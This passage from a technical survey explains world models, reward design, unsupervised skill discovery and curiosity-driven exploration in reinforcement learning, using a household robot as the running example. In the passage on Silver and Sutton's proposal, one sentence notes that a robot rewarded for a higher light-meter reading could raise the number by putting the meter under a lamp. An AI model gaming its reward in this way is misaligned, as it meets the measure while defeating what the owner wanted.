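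The same paper shows that the result for random policies holds even when the agent sees only part of the state, or nothing at all. This is possible because the goals refer to the true state and have no time limit. A blind robot needs knowledge only for its first turn. After that, it can drive around at random and will eventually have tried the sill 20 times, though it may never find out that it has achieved the goal. Cifuentes warns that a penalty for slowness might make the theorem false. If the goals referred to observations instead, a blind robot could be perfect without knowing anything about the flat.

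Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, avoids this problem by asking the agent to bet on what it will observe after a given series of actions. He also requires competence only on average over the bets. His proofs rest on a simple relationship. If the robot makes the wrong bet with probability w, and the true chance differs from ½ by m, the share of the best success rate that it loses is

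w · 4m / (1 + 2m).

For an outcome with an 80% chance, m is 0.3, and a robot that bets wrongly 10% of the time loses 7.5%. A robot that loses little must therefore bet correctly whenever the chance is far from even. Bets reveal little when the chance is nearly even, because wrong bets then lose almost nothing.

Yes-or-no bets of this kind don't reveal the probabilities themselves. Suppose the kitchen lamp is on with probability 0.6 in one flat and 0.9 in another. A robot in the hall bets on "on" in both. Nayebi solves this by letting the robot choose between this bet and lotteries with known odds. With ten lotteries, at 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%, a perfect robot prefers the lamp to six of them in the first flat and to nine in the second. With K lotteries, the average squared error in the estimated probabilities is at most 2δ̄ + 1/(4K²), where δ̄ is the average loss.

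He also proved that such an agent needs memory. Two histories may end with the same image of the hall, even though the robot left the lamp on in one and off in the other. If the right bets have a 90% chance of success and the robot can't tell the histories apart, it loses at least 44% on average. This holds only for differences that the bets test, so the theorems don't show that an agent must remember whether it left the television on if no goal depends on it.

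Even with a perfect table of probabilities, the robot can't always work out what would have happened if it had acted differently. Suppose the lamp ends up on half the time, whether the robot pushes the switch gently or hard. A hidden coin toss may decide the outcome regardless of the push, or it may decide which of the two pushes works, so that the other push would have had the opposite result. Both possibilities give the same probabilities, so the robot can't use the table to determine which is true.

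### A prediction does not rank outcomes

In all these results, a model is inferred from an agent that already has goals. An unsupervised agent might learn an excellent model before it has any goals, but the model would not give it a goal.

In the first section's example, the owner gave a point for each step at the light switch, and one of the robot's policies was worth 8.1. If the owner takes away a point for each step instead, the same policy is worth −8.1, although the robot's prediction has not changed. More generally, any deterministic policy is optimal for some reward, such as 1 point for following the policy and 0 for anything else. Knowing the transition probabilities perfectly therefore doesn't rule out any deterministic policy as optimal.

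Richens and colleagues describe a triangle of environment, goal and policy, in which any two help to determine the third. Planning finds a policy from a model of the environment and a goal, inverse reinforcement learning infers a goal from a policy and a model, and their own procedure infers a model from a policy and its goals. The model alone determines neither the goal nor the policy. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, also separates the model from the goal and the policy. In his equations, the policy and the reward depend on the task, but the transition probabilities don't. He assumes that someone provides the task.

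Some systems trained only to predict do seem to pursue goals. Zhu points out that a policy can itself be a prediction of which action comes next. If a model learns from records of people fetching balls, a robot that carries out the model's predictions will fetch balls too, but the preference for fetching came from those people. A robot that had learned only from its own random driving would predict more random driving.

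Another objection is that a model can reveal which states are useful for many purposes. A charged battery, for example, helps a robot with almost any task. But this makes a full battery better than an empty one only if the robot will want to do something. Curiosity also adds a preference to the model, since an agent with the same model could seek low prediction error instead of high. Some agents form preferred states from their own experience, as a later section describes, but they too need a rule for turning experience into preferences.

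### Where the preferences could come from

David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton accept in *Reward is enough* (2021) that prediction provides no principle for choosing actions. They hypothesise that maximising reward in a rich environment is enough to produce perception, language, social skills and the other abilities associated with intelligence. The reward can be very simple. An agent that gets 1 point for each round pebble it collects may have to learn to recognise pebbles, travel to beaches, and understand tides and other collectors. On this view, an agent learns a world model, like many other things, because it helps to earn reward.

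The theorem of Richens and colleagues partly supports Silver and colleagues, because an environment that requires competence at many long goals also requires a model. The calculation by Harwood and colleagues is a weak objection to their view, because the 200 bits come from a world of only 100 states and the number grows with the size of the world. Learning time is a bigger problem. A robot that drives at random almost never reaches the far corner of the flat, and until it does, it learns nothing from a reward placed there. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that they offer no guarantee about how much experience their agents would need. Even if reward is enough in principle, learning from it may be impractically slow without curiosity or prediction.

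In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton argue that agents should learn mainly from long streams of their own experience, with rewards based on measurable results in the environment. A health assistant might learn from a user's heart rate and sleep, and a language tutor from exam results. A network would combine the measurements into one reward, and the user's feedback would adjust it. Silver and Sutton prefer this to having people rate an answer before anyone has seen its consequences, since raters may not recognise an idea that is better than their own.

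A measurement can serve as a reward only once someone decides whether higher or lower is better. For a light meter in a flat, a higher number is better when the owner is reading and worse when the owner is asleep. The preference therefore still comes from a person, and the reward is extrinsic. A robot rewarded for a higher number could also raise it by putting the meter under a lamp. Silver and Sutton expect feedback to correct such mistakes as they appear, which seems reasonable if the mistakes are visible and reversible.

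In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, proposed separating an agent's goals from its world model. The agent learns the world model by predicting what it will observe. A separate module contains costs that the designer fixes, comparable to pain or hunger, and a trainable critic that predicts those costs further into the future. To act, the agent searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest predicted cost. LeCun gives trial-and-error learning from rewards a small role, because one number per attempt contains far less information than the next camera image. In talks since 2023, he has called this design "objective-driven AI" and added guardrails, which are fixed constraints that every plan must satisfy.

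This addresses the slow learning that is a problem for *Reward is enough*, but the fixed costs are difficult to write. A cost for a low battery is easy because a sensor measures the charge directly. A cost for frightening the cat has to refer to the cat, and the designer doesn't know in advance how the world model will represent cats, or whether it will represent fear at all. Somebody would probably have to label examples. The critic doesn't solve this, because it learns to predict the fixed costs and so misses whatever they leave out. Searching for the lowest-cost plan also makes errors in the model more dangerous. If the robot's model leaves out the small chance of falling down the stairs, a route along the edge will have no higher predicted cost than other routes, and a guardrail against falling won't exclude it because the model predicts no fall.

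## Skills learned without reward: proofs and tests of what they cover

A designer who doesn't know an agent's future tasks can't write rewards or costs for them, but the agent can still learn a set of behaviours, called skills, to choose from later. A single policy π(a | s, z) takes the current state s and a code z, and different codes produce different skills. The robot in the flat might drive to the kitchen under code 1 and circle the sofa under code 2.

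### From empowerment to skills

Skill discovery extends an older idea, empowerment, which measures how many distinguishable outcomes an agent's actions can produce. The formal definition is

max I(A; S′),

where A is the action, S′ the resulting state, and the maximum runs over all ways of choosing actions at random. I is mutual information, the amount by which seeing the resulting state reduces uncertainty about the action. If the environment contains no randomness, empowerment is log₂ of the number of different outcomes. In the middle of a room, the robot's four actions lead to four different states, which makes 2 bits. In a gap so narrow that the robot can only turn, driving forward and driving back both leave it where it was, so it has three outcomes and 1.58 bits. With its wheels spinning under the sofa, it has one outcome and 0 bits. The television's flicker adds nothing, because it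 provides no information about what the robot did.

Over ten steps the robot has about a million possible action sequences, but they end in at most 100 states, so its empowerment can't exceed 6.6 bits. A fixed sequence also goes wrong as soon as a wheel slips, whereas a policy can correct for the slip. Skill discovery therefore replaces the actions with whole behaviours and maximises

I(S; Z) = H(Z) − H(Z | S),

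where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the skill code beforehand and H(Z | S) is the uncertainty that remains after seeing a state the agent visits. Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity Is All You Need*, point out that this can be interpreted as the empowerment of an agent whose actions are skills.

### How DIAYN trains skills

Their algorithm, DIAYN, repeats four steps:

1. Draw a code z at random, with the same probability for every code, and keep it for the whole episode.
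2. Act with the policy π(a | s, z).
3. Train a classifier q(z | s) to guess the code from each state the agent visits.
4. Train the policy with the intrinsic reward r = log q(z | s) − log p(z), where p(z) is the probability of drawing z.

With ten skills, p(z) is 0.1. If the classifier gives the right code a probability of 90%, the reward is 2.2. At 10%, which is no better than chance, the reward is 0, and at 1% it is −2.3. The policy and the classifier both do better when different skills visit different states, so their objectives align. The reward subtracts log p(z) because log q is never positive, and an agent rewarded with log q alone would end the episode early, if it could, to avoid further losses.

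DIAYN also gives the policy a bonus for acting randomly. A skill that moves at random can stay recognisable only by keeping away from the states that other skills visit. Two skills on a square grid do best when each wanders evenly over its own half, apart from a small effect at the border. Random moves near the border make the skills harder to tell apart, so DIAYN favours short borders. In the flat, two skills would probably divide the space at a doorway.

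An earlier method, Variational Intrinsic Control, learned how often to use each skill. Skills that were already distinctive got more practice, and the method soon used only a handful. Drawing all codes equally often solved this problem.

Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues tested DIAYN on simulated bodies. A two-legged "half-cheetah" learned to run forwards and backwards and to do flips. A four-legged "ant" learned to jump and to walk in curves, though never in a straight line. They then took the skill with the highest score on each benchmark task and trained it further with the task reward. This skill improved faster than a policy with random initial weights, but the comparison doesn't count the pretraining steps. They also trained a second policy to pick a new skill every 10 or 100 steps. It learned to jump hurdles and to visit five waypoints in order, tasks on which ordinary reinforcement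 learning did poorly. On the waypoint task, the second policy did better when the classifier saw only the ant's centre of mass, but this relied on people knowing what matters for the task.

### How many optimal policies the skills include

In *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021) asked whether such a set contains an optimal policy for every possible reward. They represent a policy by the share of its discounted time that it spends in each state, which is (1 − γ) times the successor measure from the first section. The policy that drove from the hall to the light switch had counts of 1, 0.9 and 8.1, so its shares are 0.1, 0.09 and 0.81. These shares are the coordinates of a point. Multiplying each share by the reward in its state and adding the results gives (1 − γ) times the policy's value.

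The points that policies can achieve fill a polytope, a shape with flat sides and corners. It has no dents or holes, because an agent can choose between any two policies by tossing a coin at the start of each episode, which achieves the point halfway between theirs. For any reward that depends only on the state, at least one corner is optimal, and every corner is optimal for some reward. A complete set of skills would therefore have to include every corner.

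Mutual information has a simple meaning in this picture. It equals

I(S; Z) = Σ p(z) · KL(ρ_z ‖ ρ̄),

where ρ_z is the point for skill z, ρ̄ is the average over all skills, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another. The sum is largest when the agent uses only the policies furthest from the average. These are all corners, so every skill learned this way is optimal for some reward.

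However, all the skills must also be equally far from the average, which limits their number. The average has |S| − 1 free coordinates, because the shares add up to 1, and the common distance brings the number of unknowns to |S|. Each skill adds one equation, so after |S| skills the unknowns are fixed, and another corner could be at the same distance only by coincidence. The theorem's regularity condition rules out such coincidences, and under it the method finds at most |S| distinct skills.

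With 10 states and 2 actions, the limit is 10 skills, and adding more codes only produces duplicates. A deterministic policy chooses one of 2 actions in each of 10 states, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 such policies. Each may be a separate corner, in which case the skills miss at least 1,014 corners. For the robot, with 100 states and 4 actions, the limit is 100 skills, while there may be up to 4¹⁰⁰ corners, or about 10⁶⁰.

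The method can also find fewer than |S| skills, and Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine show a case with three states in which it learns only two. To see how this can happen, suppose the polytope is a triangle with these corners:

- A spends 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 of its time in the three states.
- B spends 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1.
- C spends 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2.

The average of A and B is (0.45, 0.45, 0.1). A and B each diverge from it by 0.31, but C diverges by only 0.04. Using C would lower the mutual information, so the method learns only A and B. If the owner later gives a point for each step in the third state, C would earn twice as many points as A or B. If C relies on an action that neither A nor B ever takes, switching between them mid-episode doesn't help.

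Including actions in the mutual information raises the limit to |S||A| skills, or 20 in the first example, but the extra skills may differ only in their actions. In a test with three states and four actions, this version found three of the six corners, the same number as before. Training one skill for each combination of state and action also misses some optimal policies. Jin and colleagues' agent learned a similar set of policies but used them only to collect data for planning, so the missing policies didn't limit which tasks it could do.

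The theorem applies to an idealised method that can choose any policies and how often to use each one. DIAYN uses all its codes equally often and has to fit every skill into one network, so it may learn a different number of skills.

### The best starting point for a worst-case reward

The same paper contains a more encouraging result about the average ρ̄. Suppose an agent starts with some state distribution ρ, learns the reward r, and moves to a new distribution ρ*. Its cost is

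(E_best[r] − E_ρ*[r]) + KL(ρ* ‖ ρ),

where E is the expected reward. The first part is regret, the reward lost compared with the best policy for r. The second is a charge for moving far from the starting point. The agent chooses ρ* to make the total as small as possible, while an opponent who knows ρ chooses r to make it as large as possible. The theorem states that the agent's best starting point is the average state distribution of the skills that maximise mutual information.

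Pushing skills apart produces a good place to start because it moves their average towards the point with the smallest distance to its furthest corner. In the triangle, an agent that starts from the average of A and B has a penalty of at most 0.31, while one that starts from A can have a penalty of up to 1.46 because B is so far away.

An agent can start from this average by drawing a skill at random in each episode. In the DIAYN experiments, Eysenbach and colleagues instead started from the single skill that scored best on the task, so the faster learning they measured doesn't test the theorem.

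The adaptation step is also much simpler than real learning. It changes the state distribution directly and exactly, and is equivalent to one step of natural gradient descent, an optimisation method that measures the size of a step by how much the distribution changes. A real agent can change only its network's weights, and has to explore to learn how each change affects where it goes. The guarantee is also for the worst possible reward, so an owner who mostly wants ordinary errands done might prefer a different starting point.

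### Skills that stand still

Simulated bodies have continuous states, so a limit of |S| skills hardly restricts them. The main problem for skill learning here is that mutual information ignores distance. Two skills that leave the robot on neighbouring squares are as easy to tell apart as two that leave it in different rooms. Nearby places are easier to learn to reach, so the agent has no reason to go further.

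Park, Choi and colleagues (2022) found this in experiments reported in *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery*. When they trained the ant using DIAYN with a code of two continuous numbers, it learned to strike different poses on the spot. Both the ant and the half-cheetah ended their episodes closer to their initial state, on average, than bodies that moved at random. On a hurdle task, DIAYN's skills became less useful the longer the half-cheetah practised them. These results are compatible with the half-cheetahs that learned to run in 2018, because many different sets of skills maximise mutual information, and the objective doesn't favour the sets that include running.

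### Rewarding distance

Park, Choi and colleagues' own method, LSD, treats z as a direction. It learns features φ(s) and gives the policy the reward

r = (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z,

so the agent earns more the further it moves along z in feature space. The features must obey ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ ≤ ‖x − y‖ for all states x and y. Without this constraint, φ could turn a twitch of the leg into a huge distance. With it, a large change in the features requires at least as large a change in the state.

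The features also let the agent reach a goal g without further training, by setting z to the direction of φ(g) − φ(s) and updating z as it moves. In a test where the agent moved a point on a plane, with goals up to 10 units from the centre along each axis, LSD reached all of them and DIAYN 41%. With goals up to 80 units away, far outside the training area, LSD reached 92% and DIAYN 5%. A DIAYN variant whose policy did not receive the agent's position as input matched LSD at 10 units but reached only 15% at 80.

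LSD depends on the choice of state representation, because rescaling a joint angle changes the distance between states. It also struggles with camera images, since switching off a lamp changes almost every pixel while crossing a plain carpet changes very few.

Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023), in *METRA*, replaced this distance with the smallest number of steps needed to get from one state to another. They require

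‖φ(s) − φ(s′)‖ ≤ 1

for any two states one step apart. It follows that states ten steps apart can differ by at most 10 in the features. If any picture on the television can follow any other within one step, the whole range of pictures can contribute a difference of at most 1. A trip across the flat can contribute much more, so METRA gives priority to movement. It deliberately leaves out detail, and with a two-number code it may learn to run in every direction but not to hold every possible pose.

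METRA learned to move a simulated humanoid and a four-legged robot in many directions from 64 × 64 camera images. None of the earlier methods that the researchers tested learned to do this, including several that reward novelty or prediction error. But the researchers had coloured the floor so that the agent could infer its location from the image, which is another way of building human knowledge into what the agent senses.

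METRA also assumes that going somewhere takes about as long as coming back. If the robot can roll off a step in one move but needs ten to return by a ramp, φ can place the two states at most 1 apart. The agent then has little incentive to learn the long way back.

### Whether distance explains the improvement

Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues (2024), in *Can a MISL Fly?*, argue that METRA can still be understood as a form of mutual-information skill learning. They point out that its training procedure enforces the distance constraint only on average. After 20 million steps with the ant, the average squared feature distance per step was 0.988, close to the limit of 1, but individual steps varied, so the constraint didn't hold for every pair of neighbouring states. They also show that METRA's training of φ approximately maximises a lower bound on the mutual information between skills and transitions:

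E[(φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z] − E[ log E_z′[ exp((φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z′) ] ].

The first term makes each step match the code that produced it. The second makes it match randomly drawn codes z′ less well.

Their own method, contrastive successor features, trains φ on this bound directly but rewards the policy with only the bound's first term. It did about as well as METRA across six simulated environments. When the researchers included the second term in the reward, the ant failed to discover skills. Mutual information can therefore explain how the features are learned, but maximising it alone doesn't make the ant explore.

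LSD, METRA and contrastive successor features all use the same formula for the policy's reward and differ mainly in how they train φ. The theorem that limits the number of skills doesn't apply directly to them, because none of their policies maximises I(S; Z) alone. Their coverage is limited instead by the size of the code z. Once φ is fixed, each z defines one ordinary reward, so a code with two numbers prepares the agent for only a two-dimensional family of rewards. Zheng and colleagues also leave open whether their method would work in environments with many objects, randomness and hidden information.

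### Stale labels and skills tied to one place

Park, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Generalizable Skill Policy with Data-Efficient Unsupervised RL*, identified two further problems and proposed GenDa to solve them. The first is that stored experience goes out of date. Code 1 may take the robot to the hall early in training and to the kitchen later, but the old records still connect code 1 with the hall. GenDa replaces each old code with the direction of φ(s_T) − φ(s_0), where s_0 and s_T are the first and last states of the episode and φ is a slowly updated copy of the current features. An extra term spreads these directions out, since φ could otherwise assign the same direction to every episode.

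The second problem is that policies overfit to the locations where they were trained. In training, METRA's humanoid always started from the same spot, and when it started elsewhere, the same code produced a different path. To address this, GenDa gives the policy an encoding of the state that leaves out the information already in φ, which is mostly information about location.

To test the skills, the researchers froze them and trained a second policy, with a task reward, to choose among them. These are the shares of goals reached by bodies with numerical sensors, averaged over four runs:

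| Body and task | Contrastive successor features | METRA | GenDa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, usual start | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.83 |
| Humanoid, random start | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.68 |
| Humanoid, hard maze | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.41 |
| Quadruped, usual start | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Quadruped, random start | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.35 |
| Dog, usual start | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.55 |

The older methods did worse from a random start than from the usual one, which shows how much they depended on location. The area a skill covers in pretraining is therefore a poor guide to whether it will work elsewhere. GenDa also needed less experience. With 2 million pretraining steps instead of 10 million, the humanoid still reached 73% of goals from the usual start and 77% from a random one, though its success in the hard maze fell from 41% to 14%.

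GenDa's advantage was smaller with camera images. Its humanoid reached 30% of goals from a random start, compared with 16% for METRA. Unfamiliar floor patterns also reduced the area its quadruped covered. The method is poorly suited to delicate work with objects because rewarding distance encourages large movements.

Lintunen and Machado (2026), in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, tested skills in a more varied setting, Atari games. Their agent, Wayfarer, learns features that change slowly as it plays, and trains two skills for each feature, one to increase it and one to decrease it. Some things that change slowly, such as a timer, are outside the agent's control, so Wayfarer also trains an inverse model, which encourages the features to reflect things it can control. The skills learn only from intrinsic reward, but a separate policy uses the game score to learn when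 to use them. That policy also affects what data the skills learn from, so Wayfarer as a whole is not an unsupervised agent.

On ten difficult games, Wayfarer's median score relative to human players was 2.51 times that of a version without skills, but its mean was only 1.21 times as high. Some skills worked in places the agent had never seen. After practising only in the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent had one skill for climbing down ladders and another for moving along ropes, and both also avoided deadly skulls in new rooms. In *Pitfall!*, it learned to cross a deadly puddle and climb out of holes, but it never scored above zero.

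## Simulation experiments on curiosity and novelty

An agent that learns skills earns reward for behaviours it can tell apart, while a curious agent earns reward for encountering things it doesn't yet know, such as a room it has never entered or a switch whose effect it can't predict. The main methods differ in how they measure what the agent doesn't know. The choice of measure would hardly matter in a flat where nothing unpredictable happens, but if a television is on, it can determine whether the robot explores the other rooms or keeps watching the screen.

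### Prediction error and the television

The curiosity reward that Pathak and colleagues proposed in 2017, known as ICM, is the squared error of a forward model that predicts learned features instead of pixels. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* writes the same idea more generally as

r = −log p(φ(s′) | s, a),

where p is the probability that the model gave to the features the agent then observed. Squared error corresponds to a model that predicts a bell curve of fixed width. With logarithms to base 2, the reward is in bits.

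Suppose the robot presses the light switch for the first time, and its model gives the lamp a 50% chance of coming on. The robot gets a reward of 1 bit. After enough presses, the model gives the right outcome a probability of 99%, and the reward drops to 0.014 bits. The reward shrinks as the model improves, but in ICM it can rise again because the features keep changing during training.

The television shows one of 256 equally likely images at each step. Even the best possible model can only give each image a probability of 1/256, so the robot earns 8 bits per frame indefinitely. With γ = 0.9, staying in front of the screen is worth 8 / (1 − 0.9) = 80 bits. A ten-step trip elsewhere gives up 52 of those bits, so the robot goes only if it expects to earn more than that on the trip. The rest of the flat becomes more predictable with every visit, so eventually no trip is worthwhile.

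ICM's features leave out a television that flickers by itself, but the method fails if the robot can change the picture by pressing a remote control. A new picture is then evidence that the robot pressed the remote, so the features have to encode something about the picture, and the forward model still can't predict the next one. Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019) acknowledge this weakness in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*.

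### What agents learned from curiosity alone in 2018

*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* was the first big test of prediction error as an agent's only reward. It covered 54 simulated environments: 48 Atari games, *Super Mario Bros.*, two-player Pong, a four-legged walker, a juggling task and two 3D mazes. The researchers recorded game scores but didn't show them to the agents.

*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* compared several kinds of features for the agent to predict. Predicting raw pixels worked badly everywhere. Agents with inverse-model features, as in ICM, scored higher than random play in 75% of the Atari games, and agents with features from a network with fixed random weights did so in 70%, which suggests these games are visually simple. But the inverse-model features transferred better. After curiosity training on the first level of *Super Mario Bros.*,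 both kinds helped on a level with similar colours, but only the inverse-model features helped on a night-time level.

With 2,048 copies of the game running in parallel, the Mario agent discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. The walker learned to move with something like a gait, and the juggler learned to hit the balls. Two curiosity-driven agents playing Pong kept up rallies so long that the emulator malfunctioned.

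The agents' scores rise even though their reward doesn't depend on the score. In Breakout, hitting bricks makes the remaining pattern more complicated and harder to predict, which a curious agent is rewarded for. The researchers suggest that game designers generally make successful play lead to new things. When score and novelty don't go together, a curious agent can do worse than a random one, as happened in Atlantis and Ice Hockey. The results are therefore evidence about how games are designed for people as much as about curiosity.

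Episode endings also helped, even though the agents received no end-of-episode signal. An agent that lost its last life returned to the start, which it could already predict well, so the curious agents learned to avoid dying. This incentive comes from the reset, so it would disappear for a robot that nobody returns to its starting point.

The researchers saw no television problem in the games, so they tried to create one by putting a television in a nine-room maze and giving the agent an action that changed the channel. The agent also received an extrinsic reward of 1 for reaching the furthest room. Without the television, curious agents typically learned to reach that room every time, while agents with only the extrinsic reward never found it. With the television, the curious agents learned far more slowly, though some still succeeded after long training.

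### Agents that predict their own errors

Nick Haber and colleagues simulated infant-like play in *Learning to Play with Intrinsically-Motivated Self-Aware Agents* (2018). Their agent had a world model and a self-model, which learned to predict the size of the world model's errors. The agent chose actions for which the self-model predicted large errors.

*Learning To Explore With Predictive World Model Via Self-Supervised Learning* (Santana, Costa and Colombini, 2023) reports that its agents learned to move around, attend selectively to objects and interact with them. New abilities appeared in stages, as they do in babies. The agents' visual features also worked better than those of competing methods for detecting, locating and recognising objects, and for predicting physical events.

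The resemblance to babies is weak evidence that infants learn in the same way. An agent's own movement is probably easier to predict than a collision between objects, so many kinds of learner would master movement first. A self-model also would not stop the agent from seeking out the television, since it would correctly predict large errors there.

### Predicting a fixed random network

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, list four reasons why a prediction may be wrong: the model has seen too few similar examples, the outcome is random, the model lacks information or capacity, or training has failed to find the best predictor. Only the lack of examples is a good reason to explore. Their method, RND, removes randomness and missing information by changing what the agent predicts. A target network f has random weights that never change, and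 a predictor f̂ learns to reproduce its output for each image the agent sees. The reward is

r = ‖f̂(s′) − f(s′)‖².

The correct answer depends only on the robot's current image, so it is not random. The error is large for unfamiliar images and shrinks as the predictor trains on similar ones.

In front of the television, the robot can learn the target's output for all 256 images. It needs about 1,570 frames on average to see every image at least once, and more to learn them well, after which the reward fades. If the screen shows random black and white pixels instead, the robot practically never sees the same picture twice, so the reward falls only if the predictor generalises from one screen of static to another.

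*Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) tested a similar situation in a four-room maze where one room added a random number to the agent's observation at every step. The RND agent spent roughly two to four times as long in that room as an agent that practised reaching a goal.

RND worked well in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where random play almost never scores. Without access to the score, agents consistently found more than half of the 24 rooms on the first level, and one found 21. They also collected keys, because locked doors blocked the way to new rooms. Once this became familiar, they had no reason to repeat it, so their scores were erratic. Most of the experiments used about 2 billion frames. Agents explored more when their expected intrinsic reward continued past a "game over", because failing a risky jump towards an unseen room then lost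 them only the time it took to get back.

The fading reward can also become a problem, because a predictor that generalises too well gives low errors even for places the agent has never visited. Burda and colleagues found no sign of this in a small test with handwritten digits, where the error on a rare digit fell only as the predictor saw more examples of it. But *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) lists the disappearing signal and sensitivity to how the random network is initialised as RND's two serious drawbacks.

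### Disagreement and learning progress

Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta train several forward models on the same task, starting from different weights and using different random samples of the data. The agent's reward is the variance of their predictions,

r = (1/K) Σ ‖f_k(s, a) − f̄(s, a)‖²,

where f_k is the prediction of model k, f̄ the average prediction and K the number of models, five in their experiments. In an unexplored kitchen the models make different guesses. Once the robot has explored it, they agree.

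The models' predictions also converge for the television. Consider one pixel that is black (0) or white (1) with equal probability. The best guess is 0.5, and its squared error stays at 0.25 however long the models train. But if each model has averaged 100 frames, the variance between the models is about 0.25 / 100 = 0.0025, and it keeps falling towards zero. The reward also doesn't depend on the actual next state, so an agent can calculate it for actions it hasn't taken. *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (2020) used this reward to train an exploration policy inside a world model.

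Learning progress rewards the improvement in a prediction instead:

r = e(θ_old) − e(θ_new),

where e is the prediction error and θ_old and θ_new are the model before and after learning. The robot earns nothing at a switch it already understands. At the television it earns a little while its model learns the average picture, and then nothing. Kim, Sano and colleagues (2020), in *Active World Model Learning with Progress Curiosity*, placed a curious agent in a simulated 3D world with other moving agents. Their version of learning progress directed its attention to behaviour that was complex but learnable, and it built better models than RND or disagreement did.

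### When the remedies fail in practice

The simplest version of learning progress is the drop in a model's prediction error on a frame after one training step on that frame. Suppose each step moves the prediction a tenth of the way towards the frame. If the pixels are randomly black or white, the average absolute error is 0.5 before the step and 0.45 after it. The robot therefore keeps earning 0.05 per pixel on every frame, even though it gets no better at predicting the next one.

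Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, tested this one-step version on a grid of 30 by 30 cells. Each cell in one half always showed the same image of 200 black or white pixels, while cells in the other half showed a new random image on every visit. After 35,000 steps, the researchers measured how well each agent's world model predicted the fixed images. Guessing 0.5 for every pixel would give an error of 7.07. These are averages over five runs:

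| How the agent explored | Error on the fixed images |
|---|---|
| Random movement | 2.35 |
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| One-step learning progress | 2.94 |
| Visit counts | 5.59 |
| RND, applied to the agent's position | 2.22 |
| RND, applied to the image | 6.84 |
| Curiosity-Critic | 1.86 |

The agent that sought prediction error learned nothing useful about the fixed images. The agent that sought one-step learning progress was less affected by the random cells but still did worse than random movement. Bhaskara and Wang attribute this to the high variance of a single observation. Their method trains a second network to estimate the error that will remain at each cell once the model has finished learning, and rewards only the error above that level. This is easier than predicting an image, because the network only has to learn how hard each cell is to predict. By step 400, its estimates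 for the random cells were within 5% of the true value. But the grid has no walls, which makes random movement unusually effective, and the method still needs testing with camera images.

*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) also replaced the single earlier error with a learned average. It compared methods on a simulated car in a valley, with a few extrinsic rewards at random places. In the noisy version, the car had an extra control that froze it in place and replaced its observation with random numbers. With noise, coverage of the car's possible states fell from 91% to 61% for ensemble disagreement, from 46% to 28% for RND, and from 91% to 13% for prediction error in inverse-model features. Coverage for the paper's own method fell only from 77% to 67%.

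An ensemble of real networks therefore doesn't ignore noise at first. Hou and colleagues argue that agents need a lot of data to separate randomness from ignorance, so noise dominates the reward early on. Training several models also takes more computation. But the ensemble explored more than their method when there was no noise, so it may be the better choice in a predictable environment.

Rewarding information gain can still draw an agent to random noise, depending on what the information is about. Belikov gives the example of a fair die. If the world model treats the number on the die as part of the state, each throw provides log 6 of new information about the state, no matter how often the die is thrown. By the same calculation, the robot gains 8 bits about what is on the screen from every television frame, whereas the information it can gain about how the flat works runs out.

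Even an agent that maximises its reward perfectly may miss the most useful observation. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes a machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent can either inspect the machine or play with a coloured display. Inspection reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but permanently switches off the display. The display's colours are random but follow a rule the agent already knows. Inspection is strictly more informative, because the agent could simulate the display for itself.

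An agent rewarded for surprise still earns 1 bit from every new colour, so all its optimal policies skip the inspection. A bonus for rarely seen observations has the same effect over 64 steps or more. Empowerment does too, because the agent keeps more influence over what it sees if the display stays on. Viteri and colleagues also prove that if there are finitely many possible worlds and the agent doesn't discount the future, every strict improvement in exploration increases the total information the agent gains about which world it is in.

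### Distance to past states

An agent can also seek rarely visited states without predicting anything. Counting visits works on a small grid, but a robot with a camera almost never receives exactly the same image twice. Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, describe a family of methods that use the distance to the nearest past states instead. A typical reward is

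r = log( 1 + (1/k) Σ ‖φ(s) − φ(s_i)‖ ),

where the sum runs over the k stored states closest to s.

This reward approximates entropy, which measures how widely the agent's visits are spread. Suppose k of N stored states lie within a distance R of s, in a feature space with d dimensions. The density of visits there is proportional to k / (N·R^d), so its negative logarithm is d·log R plus a constant. Entropy is the average negative log density, so an agent that seeks states with large R roughly maximises entropy.

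The distances shrink as the robot's memory fills up, but the reward doesn't depend on how well the robot can predict its surroundings. A robot that could predict everything in the flat would still keep moving around it to even out its visits.

The television upsets this balance. Suppose the robot can see the screen from 10 of its 100 states and its features distinguish all 256 images. It has 2,560 combinations of state and image in front of the television and 90 states elsewhere. A robot that visited all 2,650 equally often would spend 97% of its time in front of the screen.

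### Rewarding unpredictable futures

Mohamed, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Representations for Exploration*, look further ahead than the next image. Their method, C-TeC, takes a stored state s and action a, and picks a later state s_f from the same trajectory, usually one that followed soon after. Two networks encode (s, a) as φ(s, a) and s_f as ψ(s_f). Training brings the codes of matching pairs together and pushes those of mismatched pairs apart. The agent's reward is the distance that remains:

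r = ‖φ(s, a) − ψ(s_f)‖.

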